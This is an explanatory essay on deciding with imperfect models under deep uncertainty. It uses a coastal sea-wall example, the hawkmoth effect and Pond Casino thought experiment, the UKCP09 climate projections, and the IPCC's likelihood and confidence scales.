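# Making decisions with imperfect models under deep uncertainty

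## What it means to act on a model known to be wrong

Decision-making under deep uncertainty is the study of how to choose when the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely its possible futures are, or how good or bad those futures would be. It deals mostly with public decisions that have long-lasting effects, such as those about water supply, sea defences and climate policy. These decisions usually rely on a model, a simplified description of a system, often written in equations or code. The people who built the model usually readily admit that it is wrong.

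A coastal town deciding whether to build a sea wall has to work with an imperfect model. Its engineers can model sea level to the end of the century, but the model leaves out processes that may matter. Doing nothing is also a choice, and the town has to decide whether to commit the money before anyone can check the model's answer.

### Wrong in which respects

The statistician George Box used the best-known sentence on the subject, "All models are wrong but some are useful", as a heading in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building* (Box, 1979). His example is the ideal gas law, PV = RT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas through a constant R. No real gas obeys the law exactly, but it is often close, and it is based on a physical picture of how molecules behave. Box therefore saw no point in asking whether the law is true, only whether it is illuminating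 and useful. Box (1976) had already argued that scientists cannot reach a correct model by adding detail, and that they should look for what is "importantly wrong" rather than worry about minor errors.

Taken alone, the remark licenses almost anything, since the defender of a bad model can recite it as easily as the defender of a good one. It leaves open in which respects a model is wrong, and for which use. Box had an answer to the first of these that the slogan hides. Let β measure how far the world departs from some assumption, let β₀ be the value that the assumption requires, and let φ be the rate at which the result changes as β moves. For small departures,

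error in the result ≈ (β − β₀) × φ.

A large departure does little harm if φ is near zero, but a small one can do great harm if φ is large. Box's example was the assumption that data follow the bell-shaped normal curve. Tests that compare the averages of several groups are barely affected when that assumption is false. Bartlett's test, which compares how widely the groups spread, can give badly wrong results even when the departure is too slight for routine checks to detect.

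Not every statistician likes Box's slogan that all models are wrong but some are useful. *All Models are Right, Most are Useless* (Gelman, 2012) reproduces the abstract of a talk by Thad Tarpey, who holds that a model is only a way to get information out of data. Since every model is an approximation from the start, he would call a poor one useless rather than wrong. The disagreement is largely about wording, since Tarpey and Box both end up asking what the model is for.

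### Adequate for what

Many of the falsehoods in models are deliberate. An idealisation is an assumption that the modeller knows to be false, such as gas molecules that take up no room, but adopts because it makes the problem tractable or isolates one cause. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, notes that a modeller may also leave out a process she knows to be at work in order to learn how much it contributes. Anyone who judges models by how closely they resemble the world must count this omission as a flaw.

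The philosopher Wendy Parker would judge models by their adequacy for purpose. She defines a model as adequate for a purpose in a given type of use if its users are very likely to achieve that purpose. The type of use covers who the users are, their method and their circumstances. Her example is a model of storm surge, the local rise of the sea when a hurricane is near. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center want to know whether the surge at particular places will pass a hazardous level within 48 hours. If they very nearly always get this right with the model, it is adequate for that job, even if it represents the ocean inaccurately. Its success there doesn't show that it is fit to describe the same coast in 2100. A model with excellent equations can also be inadequate, for instance because the equations are so complex that its users cannot extract an explanation from them.

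Parker discusses how Haasnoot and colleagues judged the adequacy of a model they had built to screen and rank water policies for the Rhine delta in the Netherlands up to the end of this century. The model had to be fast because planners wanted to explore many courses of action within a five-year programme. The team could not directly test whether the model was adequate for this purpose, so they checked whether, in simulations of past years, it put water levels in a key set of lakes on the correct side of the thresholds for serious damage. They also checked whether altering the dikes in the model changed flood damage by amounts that experts found plausible. The model passed, and the team declared it adequate, but Parker observes that they never explained why passing these checks was enough. Such explanations are often missing, and they matter most when no better test is available.

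Scientists already judge models by their intended use to some extent. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) recounts how climate scientists treated suspect models from the recent generation known as CMIP6. They gave these models less weight or left them out when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables. However, Wallis (2026) points out in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* that the people who produce a data model are often not the people who use it, so there may be no one in a position to judge whether it suits the users' purpose. Her case comes from microbiome research and concerns only models of data, but a ministry that takes its projections from a distant modelling group could have the same problem.

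### Wrong numbers and wrong equations

Parameter uncertainty and structural error call for different remedies. Suppose the town's engineers assume that sea level rises in proportion to warming. They may not know the right constant of proportion. This is parameter uncertainty, and they can deal with it by running the model with many different constants to see how far the answers spread. Now suppose that beyond a certain temperature an ice sheet starts to collapse and the sea rises much faster. The model can't reproduce this change with any constant, because it assumes that the sea always rises in proportion to warming. This is structural error, a fault in the model's form rather than its numbers.

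Fitting a model to data can hide structural error. Box noted that standard estimation methods choose the parameters that make the remaining errors look as much like random noise as possible, even when the model is wrong. Running many different models does not help much either. Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, grant that a set of runs with different starting points or parameter values can represent uncertainty about those values, provided the equations are right. But there are uncountably many possible equations, and a handful of models from a few research groups is not a sample of them. In chaotic systems, even a slight error in the equations can grow until the forecast probabilities are misleading.

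### From risk to deep uncertainty

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. A gambler at a fair roulette wheel faces risk, because she knows the probabilities but not where the ball will land. If she did not know the probabilities either, she would face uncertainty, which later writers call Knightian uncertainty.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the American research institute RAND, went further and defined deep uncertainty. It exists where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of these:

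- the model that relates the main driving forces to one another
- the probability distributions for its key variables and parameters
- the value of the alternative outcomes

Under this definition, disagreement is enough to make a decision deeply uncertain. Everyone in the town hall may hold a confident view about the ice sheets, but the decision is still deeply uncertain if those views conflict. The same is true if residents agree on the physics but disagree about what a lost beach is worth.

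### Model-land

Thompson and Smith use the 'term "model-land" for an imaginary world in which the simulation is perfect. They use it to describe the most common mistake in this area, which is to treat the simulation's results as if they held in the real world. If the sea stays below one metre in 90 runs out of 100, the probability that it stays below one metre is 90% in model-land, but the real probability may be different. Thompson and Smith call an event that the simulation cannot produce a "Big Surprise". Such an event appears in none of the runs, so anyone who treats frequencies in the runs as probabilities gives it a probability of zero, usually without noticing.

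Thompson and Smith see two ways out, and which one is open depends on the task. In "weather-like" tasks, a forecaster can repeatedly compare predictions with outcomes to learn how many days ahead the forecasts are useful. The START Network, a group of humanitarian organisations, decides within 72 hours of an alert whether to release funds. For heatwaves in Pakistan, forecasts several days ahead proved reliable enough to act on. For some other hazards, Thompson and Smith expect the forecast to contain almost no useful information, and they would have the network set it aside and decide on other grounds, even if it is the best forecast available.

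"Climate-like" tasks offer no such practice. The town will see only one sea level in 2100, long after it has decided whether to build. Experts have to judge how far the model falls short, informed by how well it reproduces the past. Thompson and Smith give an example from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The panel judged that the temperature in 2100 had only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside the models' 90% range. Its experts, many of whom had worked on the models, thus moved more than 20 percentage points of probability outside that range.

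This second exit, expert judgement, is much more limited than the first, as Thompson and Smith accept. Nobody can score the experts' judgement either, at least not in time. Thompson and Smith also overstate their case in places. Their list of signs that someone is living in model-land includes the belief that models can produce probabilities fit for decisions, which would seem to rule out the weather forecasts they cite as good practice. The sensible reading is that people can trust a model's probabilities when these have a record of success, and that otherwise someone has to vouch for them.

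### Four rules and one sea wall

Suppose the town has three options and distinguishes three futures. The costs below are invented, in millions, and cover both construction and flood damage.

| | Low rise | Middle rise | High rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | 0 | 60 | 200 |
| Low wall | 30 | 30 | 110 |
| High wall | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The textbook rule is to minimise expected cost, which is the sum of the costs in each future weighted by their probabilities. Suppose one specialist puts the probabilities of a low, middle and high rise at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The expected cost of no wall is then 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.1 × 200 = 32, compared with 38 for the low wall and 80 for the high wall, so the town builds nothing. Another reasonable specialist could easily put the probabilities at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The expected cost is then 58 for no wall, 46 for the low wall and still 80 for the high wall,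 so the town builds the low wall.

Other rules don't use probabilities. A town that minimises its worst possible cost compares the worst cost of each option, 200, 110 and 80, and builds the high wall because its worst cost is 80. The usual complaint against this rule is that the town would make the same choice even if the chance of a high rise were one in a million.

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret, which is less pessimistic. An option's regret in a given future is its cost minus the cost of the cheapest option in that future. The lowest costs here are 0, 30 and 80.

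| Regret | Low rise | Middle rise | High rise | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | 0 | 30 | 120 | 120 |
| Low wall | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| High wall | 80 | 50 | 0 | 80 |

The low wall has the smallest worst regret, so the town builds it. The rule has faults, several of which Savage listed himself. Lempert and colleagues report that it can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters, and that participants in a group can manipulate the result. Adding an option that nobody wants can also change which option the rule selects. For example, suppose the town could build a vast barrier for 200, of which the national government would repay 180 if the sea rises high. The barrier's costs are then 200, 200 and 20, making it by far the worst choice on either set of probabilities above. But including it lowers the cheapest cost in a high rise to 20. This raises the low wall's worst regret to 90, while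 the high wall's stays at 80, so the rule now favours the high wall.

A fourth approach counts the futures in which an option does well enough. This is one way of measuring robustness, which Lempert and colleagues seek instead of optimality; they mostly measure it by small regret across a very large number of computed futures. In the sea-wall table, the option that does well enough in the most futures depends on the cost limit the town sets. Under a limit of 25 million, no wall succeeds in one future and the other options in none. Under a limit of 50 million, the low wall succeeds in two futures, no wall in one and the high wall in none. Under a limit of 100 million, the high wall succeeds in all three and the others in two. The share of successes also depends on how finely the analyst divides the futures. If "high rise" is split into two cases with the same costs, the success rate of no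 wall at the 100 million limit falls from two thirds to a half.

The limit need not be arbitrary. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, describes a simplified study of Boston's reservoirs that began with a target of at least a 95% chance of meeting demand in full in any year. The analysts worked backwards to find the combinations of temperature and rainfall at which the existing reservoirs would miss that target. Climate scientists then only had to judge whether the future climate would be one of those combinations, which is much easier than making a full forecast. The drawback is that "too dry" covers both a slight shortfall and a calamity. Helgeson also stresses that every formal rule starts from a finished table. The town cannot use a rule to discover that it left out a rise above "high", or a low wall with foundations strong enough to carry a higher one later.

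### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, think much of this is evasion. They argue that a decision-maker can always assign probabilities. The strongest support for this comes from Savage, who proved in 1954 that anyone whose preferences among uncertain prospects satisfy seven postulates will behave as though she had a single set of probabilities and maximised expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' value to her. On this view, the town's choices imply probabilities even if it says it has none.

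A little algebra brings this out. On expected cost, no wall beats the low wall exactly when

p(low) > p(middle) + 3 × p(high),

and the high wall is the cheapest option only when p(high) is above 62.5%. A council that builds the high wall is therefore acting as if a high rise were more likely than not, or as if large losses hurt out of proportion to their size (a town that a bill for 200 million would bankrupt has good reason to think so). Either way, the Bayesian says, it should write the assumption down where others can attack it. This is a good argument. Lempert and colleagues themselves allow that, where its assumptions hold, formal decision analysis is the only logically consistent basis for choosing.

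The classic reply is that reasonable people, on reflection, reject one of Savage's postulates. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes choices like these. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather win a prize if the marble drawn is red than if it is blue, because they know the odds for red. Many of the same people would rather win if the marble is blue or yellow than if it is red or yellow, because they know that 60 marbles are blue or yellow.

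No single set of probabilities fits both choices. An expected-utility maximiser who prefers red in the first case must think red more probable than blue. If she prefers blue or yellow in the second, she must think p(blue) + p(yellow) is greater than p(red) + p(yellow), and therefore that blue is more probable than red. The second pair of bets is the first pair with yellow added to both as a winning colour, and under Savage's postulates an addition common to both bets should not change her preference. Ellsberg thought the behaviour was deliberate and orderly. In his view, people give more weight to the worse possibilities when their information is poor, without actually expecting the worst.

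The fact that people choose in this way does not show that they are right to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) cites experiments in which the pattern was less common than is often assumed, and a rival explanation by Al-Najjar and Weinstein. They suggest that people treat the bets like a stranger's offer in the street and suspect that someone has rigged the unknown part. The better argument for Ellsberg's side concerns the evidence behind a probability. A probability of one half may rest on ten thousand coin tosses or on a guess, and a 2019 survey, *Decision under Uncertainty*, sets out the complaint that Bayesian theory gives this difference no role in the choice.

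With imprecise probability, the decision-maker holds a set of distributions instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens the set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. For the urn, every member gives red a probability of one third, but their probabilities for blue range from zero to two thirds. For the sea wall, suppose the committee holds the two distributions used above and every mixture of them. The expected cost then ranges from 32 to 58 for no wall and from 38 to 46 for the low wall, and is always 80 for the high wall. All the members reject the high wall, but they disagree about the other two options. A cautious town that compares options by their worst expected cost will build the low wall, since its worst is 46 and the worst for no wall is 58.

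The philosopher Adam Elga used two bets to expose a well-known weakness of sets of probabilities. One loses $10 if some event happens and wins $15 if it does not; the other wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it does not. Together they pay $5 for certain, yet someone with a wide enough range of probabilities for the event may turn down each bet as it is offered and miss that certain gain. Defenders of sets of probabilities have proposed decision rules to prevent this and similar problems. In *A counterexample to three imprecise decision theories*, Bradley finds that three recent rules have trouble making sense of aversion to ambiguity when choices come one after another. He is sympathetic to the search for a rule that prevents such problems, and thinks the search is not over.

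The Bayesian advice has a further, more practical problem in public decisions, because the theorem concerns one person's preferences and a town has thousands of people. Lempert and colleagues expect parties to a long-term dispute to pick whichever probabilities support the policy they already favour. They suggest asking instead how different the probabilities would have to be before the decision changed, which a Bayesian can do just as well. In the sea-wall table, with the middle rise held at 20%, the town should switch from no wall to the low wall once the chance of a high rise passes 15%. If estimates from specialists all lie between 1% and 5%, the town can go without a wall even if the specialists still disagree. If the estimates lie between 10% and 20%, expected cost will not settle the choice until somebody narrows the range.

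## How a small error in the equations spoils probabilities

Box argued that a small fault in a model does little harm if the result barely responds to it, and his formula measured that response by a rate φ. In some systems φ grows as the forecast reaches further ahead, until a barely visible fault in the equation dominates the answer. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) presents a thought experiment about such a system. A forecaster with unlimited computing power, good data and a very nearly correct equation opens a casino with odds based on his probabilities and goes bankrupt.

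### Two equations that nearly agree

A simpler pair of equations shows the mechanism, and anyone can follow it with a pocket calculator. Let x be the number of fish in a pond as a fraction of the most it could hold. The model turns this week's x into next week's by the rule

x → 4x(1 − x),

which mathematicians call the logistic map. Bradley, Frigg and colleagues explain the two factors in a companion paper: more fish this week means more next week, hence x, but crowding slows growth, hence 1 − x. Suppose the true rule has 3.98 in place of 4, and both start at exactly 0.3. The first step gives 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.840 in the model and 3.98 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.836 in the pond.

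| Week | Model | Truth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.836 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.546 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.994 | 0.987 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.053 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.200 | 0.112 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.636 | 0.315 |

The wrong constant never adds more than 0.005 to the gap in a week, because x(1 − x) is at most a quarter and 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005. The gap becomes large because each step also multiplies a small existing gap by about 4 − 8x, ignoring the sign, and this is close to 4 whenever x is near 0 or 1. From week three onwards x is in those regions, and the gap grows roughly three- or fourfold each week. Box's φ is 0.21 after one week and about 16 after six.

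In the better-known butterfly effect, an error in the starting point grows in the same way. If the forecaster has the right equation but starts it at 0.301 instead of 0.3, the model gives 0.26 after six weeks instead of 0.32. To account for this, forecasters run the model from many starting points that fit their measurements and report the share of runs that end in each range. If the equation is right and the starting points reflect what the forecaster knows, those shares are sound probabilities. In *The hawkmoth effect*, Thompson and Smith (2014) even call the butterfly effect a solved problem for climate prediction scientists.

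The remedy fails when the equation is wrong. Suppose the forecaster knows only that x lies between 0.2995 and 0.3005. After six weeks, every starting point in that range leads to a value between 0.29 and 0.35 under the model, but between 0.61 and 0.66 under the true rule. The forecaster's ensemble therefore assigns zero probability to what will happen, and more runs would not help, since they would all use the same equation.

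Erica Thompson named this the hawkmoth effect in her 2013 doctoral thesis, after a better-camouflaged relative of the butterfly. Thompson and Smith write in *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect* that a modeller can be arbitrarily close to the correct equations and still not be close to the correct solutions.

### The demon's apprentices

Strictly speaking, using 3.98 in place of 4 is a parameter error, and Frigg and colleagues wanted a structural one. They borrowed the demon that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, who knows the world's laws and exact present state and can calculate everything that follows. They gave him two apprentices who can also calculate without limit but have only imprecise measurements. The Senior Apprentice has the true equation, while the Freshman has one that is slightly wrong.

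The Freshman models the pond with the logistic map. The true rule for the fish density r is

r → 0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × (16/5) × r(1 − 2r² + r³).

The true equation looks quite different from the model, but it equals the model's answer multiplied by 0.98 + 0.08r(1 − r), which always lies between 0.98 and 1. The largest error in a single week is again 0.005, near r = 0.853, where the model gives 0.50031 and the true value is 0.49531. The Freshman therefore assumes that his probabilities will also be nearly right.

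To test this, Frigg and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 1 into 32 ranges and ran 1,024 starting points forward under both rules. The two sets of probabilities overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but hardly overlapped after eight. The Freshman gave the actual outcome a very low probability and gave high probabilities to outcomes that did not happen. The Senior Apprentice's probabilities became vaguer with time but never misled her.

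A single unlucky start could have produced this, so the team repeated the calculation from 2,048 randomly chosen starts. They measured the disagreement by relative entropy, the sum over all ranges of

p(Freshman) × ln[p(Freshman) / p(true)].

This score is zero when the two forecasts agree exactly, and in this experiment it could reach about 10.4. The original pair scored 8.23. At eight weeks, almost half of the pairs scored 7 or more, and the Freshman's probabilities agreed with the true ones in only about a quarter of cases. Real forecasters don't have the true probabilities to compare with their own, so they couldn't tell which cases those were.

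### The Pond Casino

The four-week forecasts still look good, so the Freshman opens a casino based on them. Gamblers bet on which of the 32 ranges will contain the population four weeks later. If he gives a range a probability of p, he pays £1/p for each winning pound bet on it.

Nine gamblers start with £1,000 each. In every round, they each stake a tenth of their money on ranges whose quoted probability falls in a particular band. The first bets on ranges with probabilities above 1/2, the second on those between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on down to the ninth, who bets on those below 1/256. The gamblers know no more about the fish than the Freshman does. After 2,500 rounds, seven have at least ten times their starting money and two are broke. When Frigg and colleagues gave the casino £1 million and repeated the game from all 2,048 starts, most casinos failed within a few rounds and the last closed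 after 40 rounds.

Small errors lose the Freshman so much money because they do not cancel. Suppose he quotes 1/64 for a range whose true probability is 1/16. He pays £64 for a winning pound, or £4 on average for every pound staked, and loses £3. If he instead quotes 1/16 when the truth is 1/64, he pays out 25p on average and gains only 75p. The successful gamblers also stake more each time, because they bet a fixed share of a growing sum.

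The Freshman can protect himself by refusing to quote any probability below a floor. In the original game, two gamblers still profit with a floor of 0.05, one with a floor of 0.1 and none with a floor of 0.2. The numbers he quotes are then no longer probabilities, because they can add up to more than 1. With a floor of 0.2, if the model gives an event a probability of 0.95, he quotes 0.95 for the event and 0.2 for its failure, which add up to 1.15. Frigg and colleagues offer this only as a tentative suggestion. It would be hard to apply outside the story, because the Freshman learned which floor was high enough by playing against the true pond.

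### Probabilities for a 25-kilometre square

Frigg and colleagues compare insurers and policymakers to the casino owner. Their main real-world example is UKCP09, a set of climate projections released in 2009 to help British planners in fields such as transport, health, water and coastal defence. The project's science report is *Climate change projections* (Murphy, Sexton and colleagues, 2009).

UKCP09 gave probabilities for squares 25 km across, small enough to distinguish London from Oxford, in overlapping 30-year periods up to 2100. For a given emission scenario, users could look up, for example, the change in temperature on the warmest day of summer or in rainfall on the wettest day of winter. Under medium emissions, the central estimate was that summer rainfall in central London would fall by between 20% and 30%.

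Frigg, Smith and Stainforth describe how UKCP09 arrived at these numbers in *An Assessment of the Foundational Assumptions in High-Resolution Climate Projections*. Most of the runs used HadSM3, a simplified global model with a grid of about 300 km and an ocean that is 50 metres deep everywhere and has no currents. The team varied 31 of its parameters over 280 runs, added 17 runs of a fuller model, and estimated statistically what HadSM3 would have produced for other parameter values. A regional model then supplied detail down to 25 km.

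Varying parameters cannot reveal structural error, as the UKCP09 team knew. They therefore assumed that

true climate = best possible run of the model + discrepancy,

where the discrepancy is a random error that follows a bell-shaped curve. To measure it directly, they would have had to compare the model with the climate of the future. They compared HadSM3 with 12 other climate models instead, and took its distance from those models as a stand-in for its distance from the real world. This "proxy assumption" is the step that Frigg and colleagues attack.

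Frigg and colleagues object that the models share faults. For example, computers of the time could not represent mountain ranges such as the Andes at their proper height and sharpness. Comparing one model with another does not expose an error that both contain. Murphy and colleagues accepted this and called their estimate a likely lower bound on the uncertainty. Frigg and colleagues think this concedes too little, because the range of probabilities may be in the wrong place as well as too narrow. They compare the method to predicting the orbit of Mercury with Newton's laws, which get it slightly wrong. An astronomer who corrected one Newtonian model using other Newtonian models would still get the orbit wrong.

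They also doubt that HadSM3 was close enough to the real climate for such a correction to work. An earlier study by Murphy and colleagues had compared 53 versions of the model with observations of 32 climate variables. Each version's average error was between 5 and 8 standard deviations. The hawkmoth effect concerns tiny errors, so this evidence has little to do with it. But the evidence makes the case against UKCP09 stronger than the fish pond example alone could, and it would still hold if the general argument about small errors failed.

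UK Climate Projections acknowledged that nobody can directly verify a forecast for 50 years ahead, but argued that there is some reason to trust a model that reproduces the recent climate and past changes in it, and does well in shorter forecasts. It also warned that finer detail does not imply higher accuracy. That is sound advice, but it is hard to apply to a table of probabilities for a single square, because the user cannot know how much to discount the probabilities.

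The successor, UKCP18, came out in 2018 and kept probabilities on a 25 km grid. It also provided sets of individual model runs at several resolutions, without probabilities, so a planner could test a scheme against each run as one possible future.

### Whether the pond is typical

The philosopher Eric Winsberg and several co-authors have objected to the argument in a series of papers. In *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, Winsberg and Goodwin (2016) find two readings of its scope, with very different consequences for climate science. The 2014 paper allows both readings. Its central claim is that "only the slightest" structural error compromises the probabilities from a nonlinear model, but it later limits the problem to predictions that a quantity will fall in a narrow range at a particular time. In *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, Goodwin and Winsberg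 treat the argument as an analogy from fish to climate, and argue that much climate modelling differs from the pond in ways that weaken the analogy.

To extend their result beyond the pond example, Frigg and colleagues appealed to structural stability. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if a small change to its equation changes its trajectories only a little. The mathematician Stephen Smale showed in 1966 that some systems cannot be approximated by a structurally stable one. Frigg and colleagues concluded that anyone who uses a nonlinear model for prediction should first argue that it is structurally stable, though they admitted they had no rigorous proof that models without this stability always give misleading probabilities.

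Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, reply that a lack of structural stability proves very little. Stability requires every closely neighbouring equation to behave similarly, so one exception is enough to break it. Its absence does not show how far the forecasts will drift apart, or how soon. They give the example of the solar system, which lacks structural stability but which astronomers still predict very well. Nabergall and colleagues add that the theorems cover only rules that can be run backwards, and the logistic map cannot be, since 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84. These objections succeed, so the mathematics that Frigg and colleagues cite does not show that small errors usually ruin forecasts.

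Nabergall and colleagues also think the example is contrived. A modeller can add any bounded function to an equation and keep the error in a single step as small as she likes by scaling the function down. The "close" neighbours of the logistic map therefore include equations with almost any behaviour, and unsurprisingly one of them diverges. They question why the errors in climate models should resemble that one.

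The charge of rigging goes too far, though the question behind it is fair. The true rule never differs from the Freshman's by more than 2%, and simply changing 4 to 3.98 damages the probabilities about as much. Nabergall and colleagues also plot the difference between the two rules for values from −2 to 3, where it becomes very large, but a fish population never leaves the range from 0 to 1. Both sides accept that there is no natural way to measure what share of all possible models behaves in a given way, so it is hard to say whether most nearby models fail.

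The remaining guide is experience, and Nabergall and colleagues would judge each case on its evidence. They report that small changes to weather and climate models usually make little difference, but they give exceptions. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy reached the United States in 2012, the European forecasting centre's ensemble predicted landfall near New York, while the American ensemble predicted that the storm would head out to sea. The difference between the models affected the forecasts more than uncertainty about the starting conditions did.

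Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, maintain that these criticisms fail. They argue that structural error limits a model's ability to produce probabilities fit for decisions if the model's dynamics are structurally unstable. This conditional claim is easier to defend than the claim about any nonlinear model, but it leaves open how severe the limit is in a given case.

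### Averages and details

By weeks 16 and 32, the Freshman's probabilities for the pond look much like the true ones again, because both have spread out into the long-run pattern that the pond follows from almost any starting point. Someone who only wanted to know how often the pond is nearly empty over many years could therefore do quite well with the wrong equation.

Many climate projections are of this kind. They concern averages over decades under a given change in greenhouse gases, so the weather on the starting day hardly matters. *Uncertainty in climate change projections*, from Britain's nuclear safety regulator (ONR), notes that small-scale behaviour such as weather may be effectively independent of the large-scale average. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Winsberg's 2018 book on climate science similarly argues that the butterfly effect is not a concern for most of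 the field.

Even if an average is immune to the butterfly effect, a wrong equation can still distort it. Frigg and colleagues point out that similar equations can have different long-run patterns, and that a warming climate has no fixed pattern to settle into. Nabergall and colleagues themselves give an example, in which some models show a massive collapse of the Atlantic's overturning circulation as the world warms while others with similar ocean mixing do not.

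The argument most weakens a probability for a narrow range of outcomes at one place and a distant date, when the model behind it has no record of success that far ahead. Low probabilities are especially suspect, since the casino lost most heavily on outcomes it had wrongly called unlikely. The argument does not apply to short-range forecasts that have proved reliable, or to the use of models to understand how a system works. It also does not undermine conclusions that rest on basic physics and observation as well as on models. Frigg, Smith and Stainforth accept that human activity is warming the planet, that land warms faster than ocean and that high latitudes warm most, and Frigg writes on his website that the limits of prediction are no excuse for inaction. A London water company could safely plan for a warmer city on this evidence. It would be unwise to size a reservoir on the assumption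 that summer rainfall will drop by 20% to 30%, and safer to check how the reservoir would cope with a much larger drop.

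## The IPCC's scales of likelihood and confidence

A water company that distrusts a model's exact probabilities still needs to know which broader findings it can rely on. For climate change, it will usually turn to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The panel's fifth report appeared in 2013 and 2014, and the first volume of its sixth in 2021. The panel is now preparing a seventh and has scheduled expert review of the first draft on the physical science for August to October this year (IPCC, 2026).

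### Two scales

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave authors two scales for expressing how sure they are, likelihood and confidence. The likelihood scale matches everyday words to probabilities.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
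| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors sometimes add "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The categories overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 95% is both likely and very likely.

The second scale is confidence, which describes how good the evidence behind a probability is. It has five levels, from very low to very high. IPCC authors judge whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust, and whether agreement is low, medium or high. Confidence rises with both, but no formula connects them. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading confidence as a probability, so "high confidence" does not mean 80% or any other figure.

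Authors can use the scales together, as in "likely, with medium confidence". If they state a likelihood alone, the reader should assume confidence is high or very high. Authors should not write "about as likely as not" when they don't know. If they cannot tell whether a quantity will rise or fall, they should give no confidence level and only describe the evidence and agreement.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that experts tend to underestimate structural uncertainty, and that groups converge on a shared view and become too sure of it. They suggest that each author write down a private estimate before the discussion starts.

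### Climate sensitivity

The scales are easiest to follow when applied to equilibrium climate sensitivity, the long-run warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. *Climate Change Assessments* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, 2017) describes the imaginary experiment that defines it, in which someone instantly doubles the carbon dioxide in the pre-industrial atmosphere, waits hundreds of years for the climate to settle, and measures the warming. The paper also lists the fifth report's conclusions about climate sensitivity. The sixth report's conclusions come from *Summary for Policymakers*, by Allan, Arias and colleagues.

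| | Fifth report | Sixth report |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | None | 3°C |
| Likely range | 1.5–4.5°C (high confidence) | 2.5–4°C (high confidence) |
| Low values | Extremely unlikely below 1°C (high confidence) | Very likely range starts at 2°C (high confidence) |
| High values | Very unlikely above 6°C (medium confidence) | Very likely range ends at 5°C (medium confidence) |

The panel's first three reports gave the same range as the fifth, 1.5 to 4.5°C, but on much less evidence. A likelihood term alone could not have shown that the evidence had grown.

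The sixth report narrowed the range for climate sensitivity by combining several kinds of evidence. Harris's *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* lists them: the physics of the individual processes, the temperature record, ancient climates, and statistical links between what models simulate for the present and for the future. If two independent kinds of evidence each make a sensitivity below 2°C improbable, together they make it more improbable still. But if they aren't independent because they share a fault, as the models behind UKCP09 did, combining them makes the range too narrow.

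None of these ranges is simply the spread of the models. In its fifth report, the panel called the models' 90% range for 2100 only "likely", which is the discount that Thompson and Smith describe. Suppose that 90% of model runs show warming of between 2 and 4°C and that the results follow a bell-shaped curve. Two thirds of the runs then fall between about 2.4 and 3.6°C. Someone who took the runs at face value would call that the likely range, but by the panel's reasoning the likely range is 2 to 4°C, which is 1.7 times as wide.

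For sensitivity in the sixth report, the panel made the opposite adjustment. Allan and colleagues note that the newest models had a wider range of sensitivities than the panel's very likely range, and a higher average than its best estimate. Clouds amplified warming about 20% more in these models than in the previous generation. The panel chose a narrower range because it had other evidence that the highest values were improbable. Readers therefore can't work out an assessed range by counting model runs, because it depends on the panel's judgement of the models.

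### Sea level and the ice sheets

In its sixth report, the IPCC could support a likelihood for only part of future sea-level rise. Allan and colleagues put the likely rise by 2100, compared with 1995–2014, at 0.28 to 0.55 metres if emissions are very low and 0.63 to 1.01 metres if they are very high, both with medium confidence. In the report's chapter on sea level, the IPCC specifies that such ranges include only processes it could project with at least medium confidence. The panel does not say how probable either emission scenario is.

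The main omission is a rapid collapse of ice sheets. One proposed mechanism is marine ice-cliff instability, in which floating ice shelves break up and expose cliffs too tall to bear their own weight, which then collapse one after another. Nobody knows how fast this could happen or whether it would happen on a large scale. Allan and colleagues therefore state separately that, under very high emissions, they cannot rule out a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150. They have low confidence in these figures and attach no probability to them.

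The IPCC used ice-cliff modelling and a structured survey of experts to produce projections that include such processes. It combined them in a "p-box", which sets outer limits on the probability of each amount of sea-level rise without settling on one distribution. The panel calls the result a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline". According to the Synthesis Report, the IPCC's graph shows the 83rd percentile of these projections, so even that curve is not a worst case.

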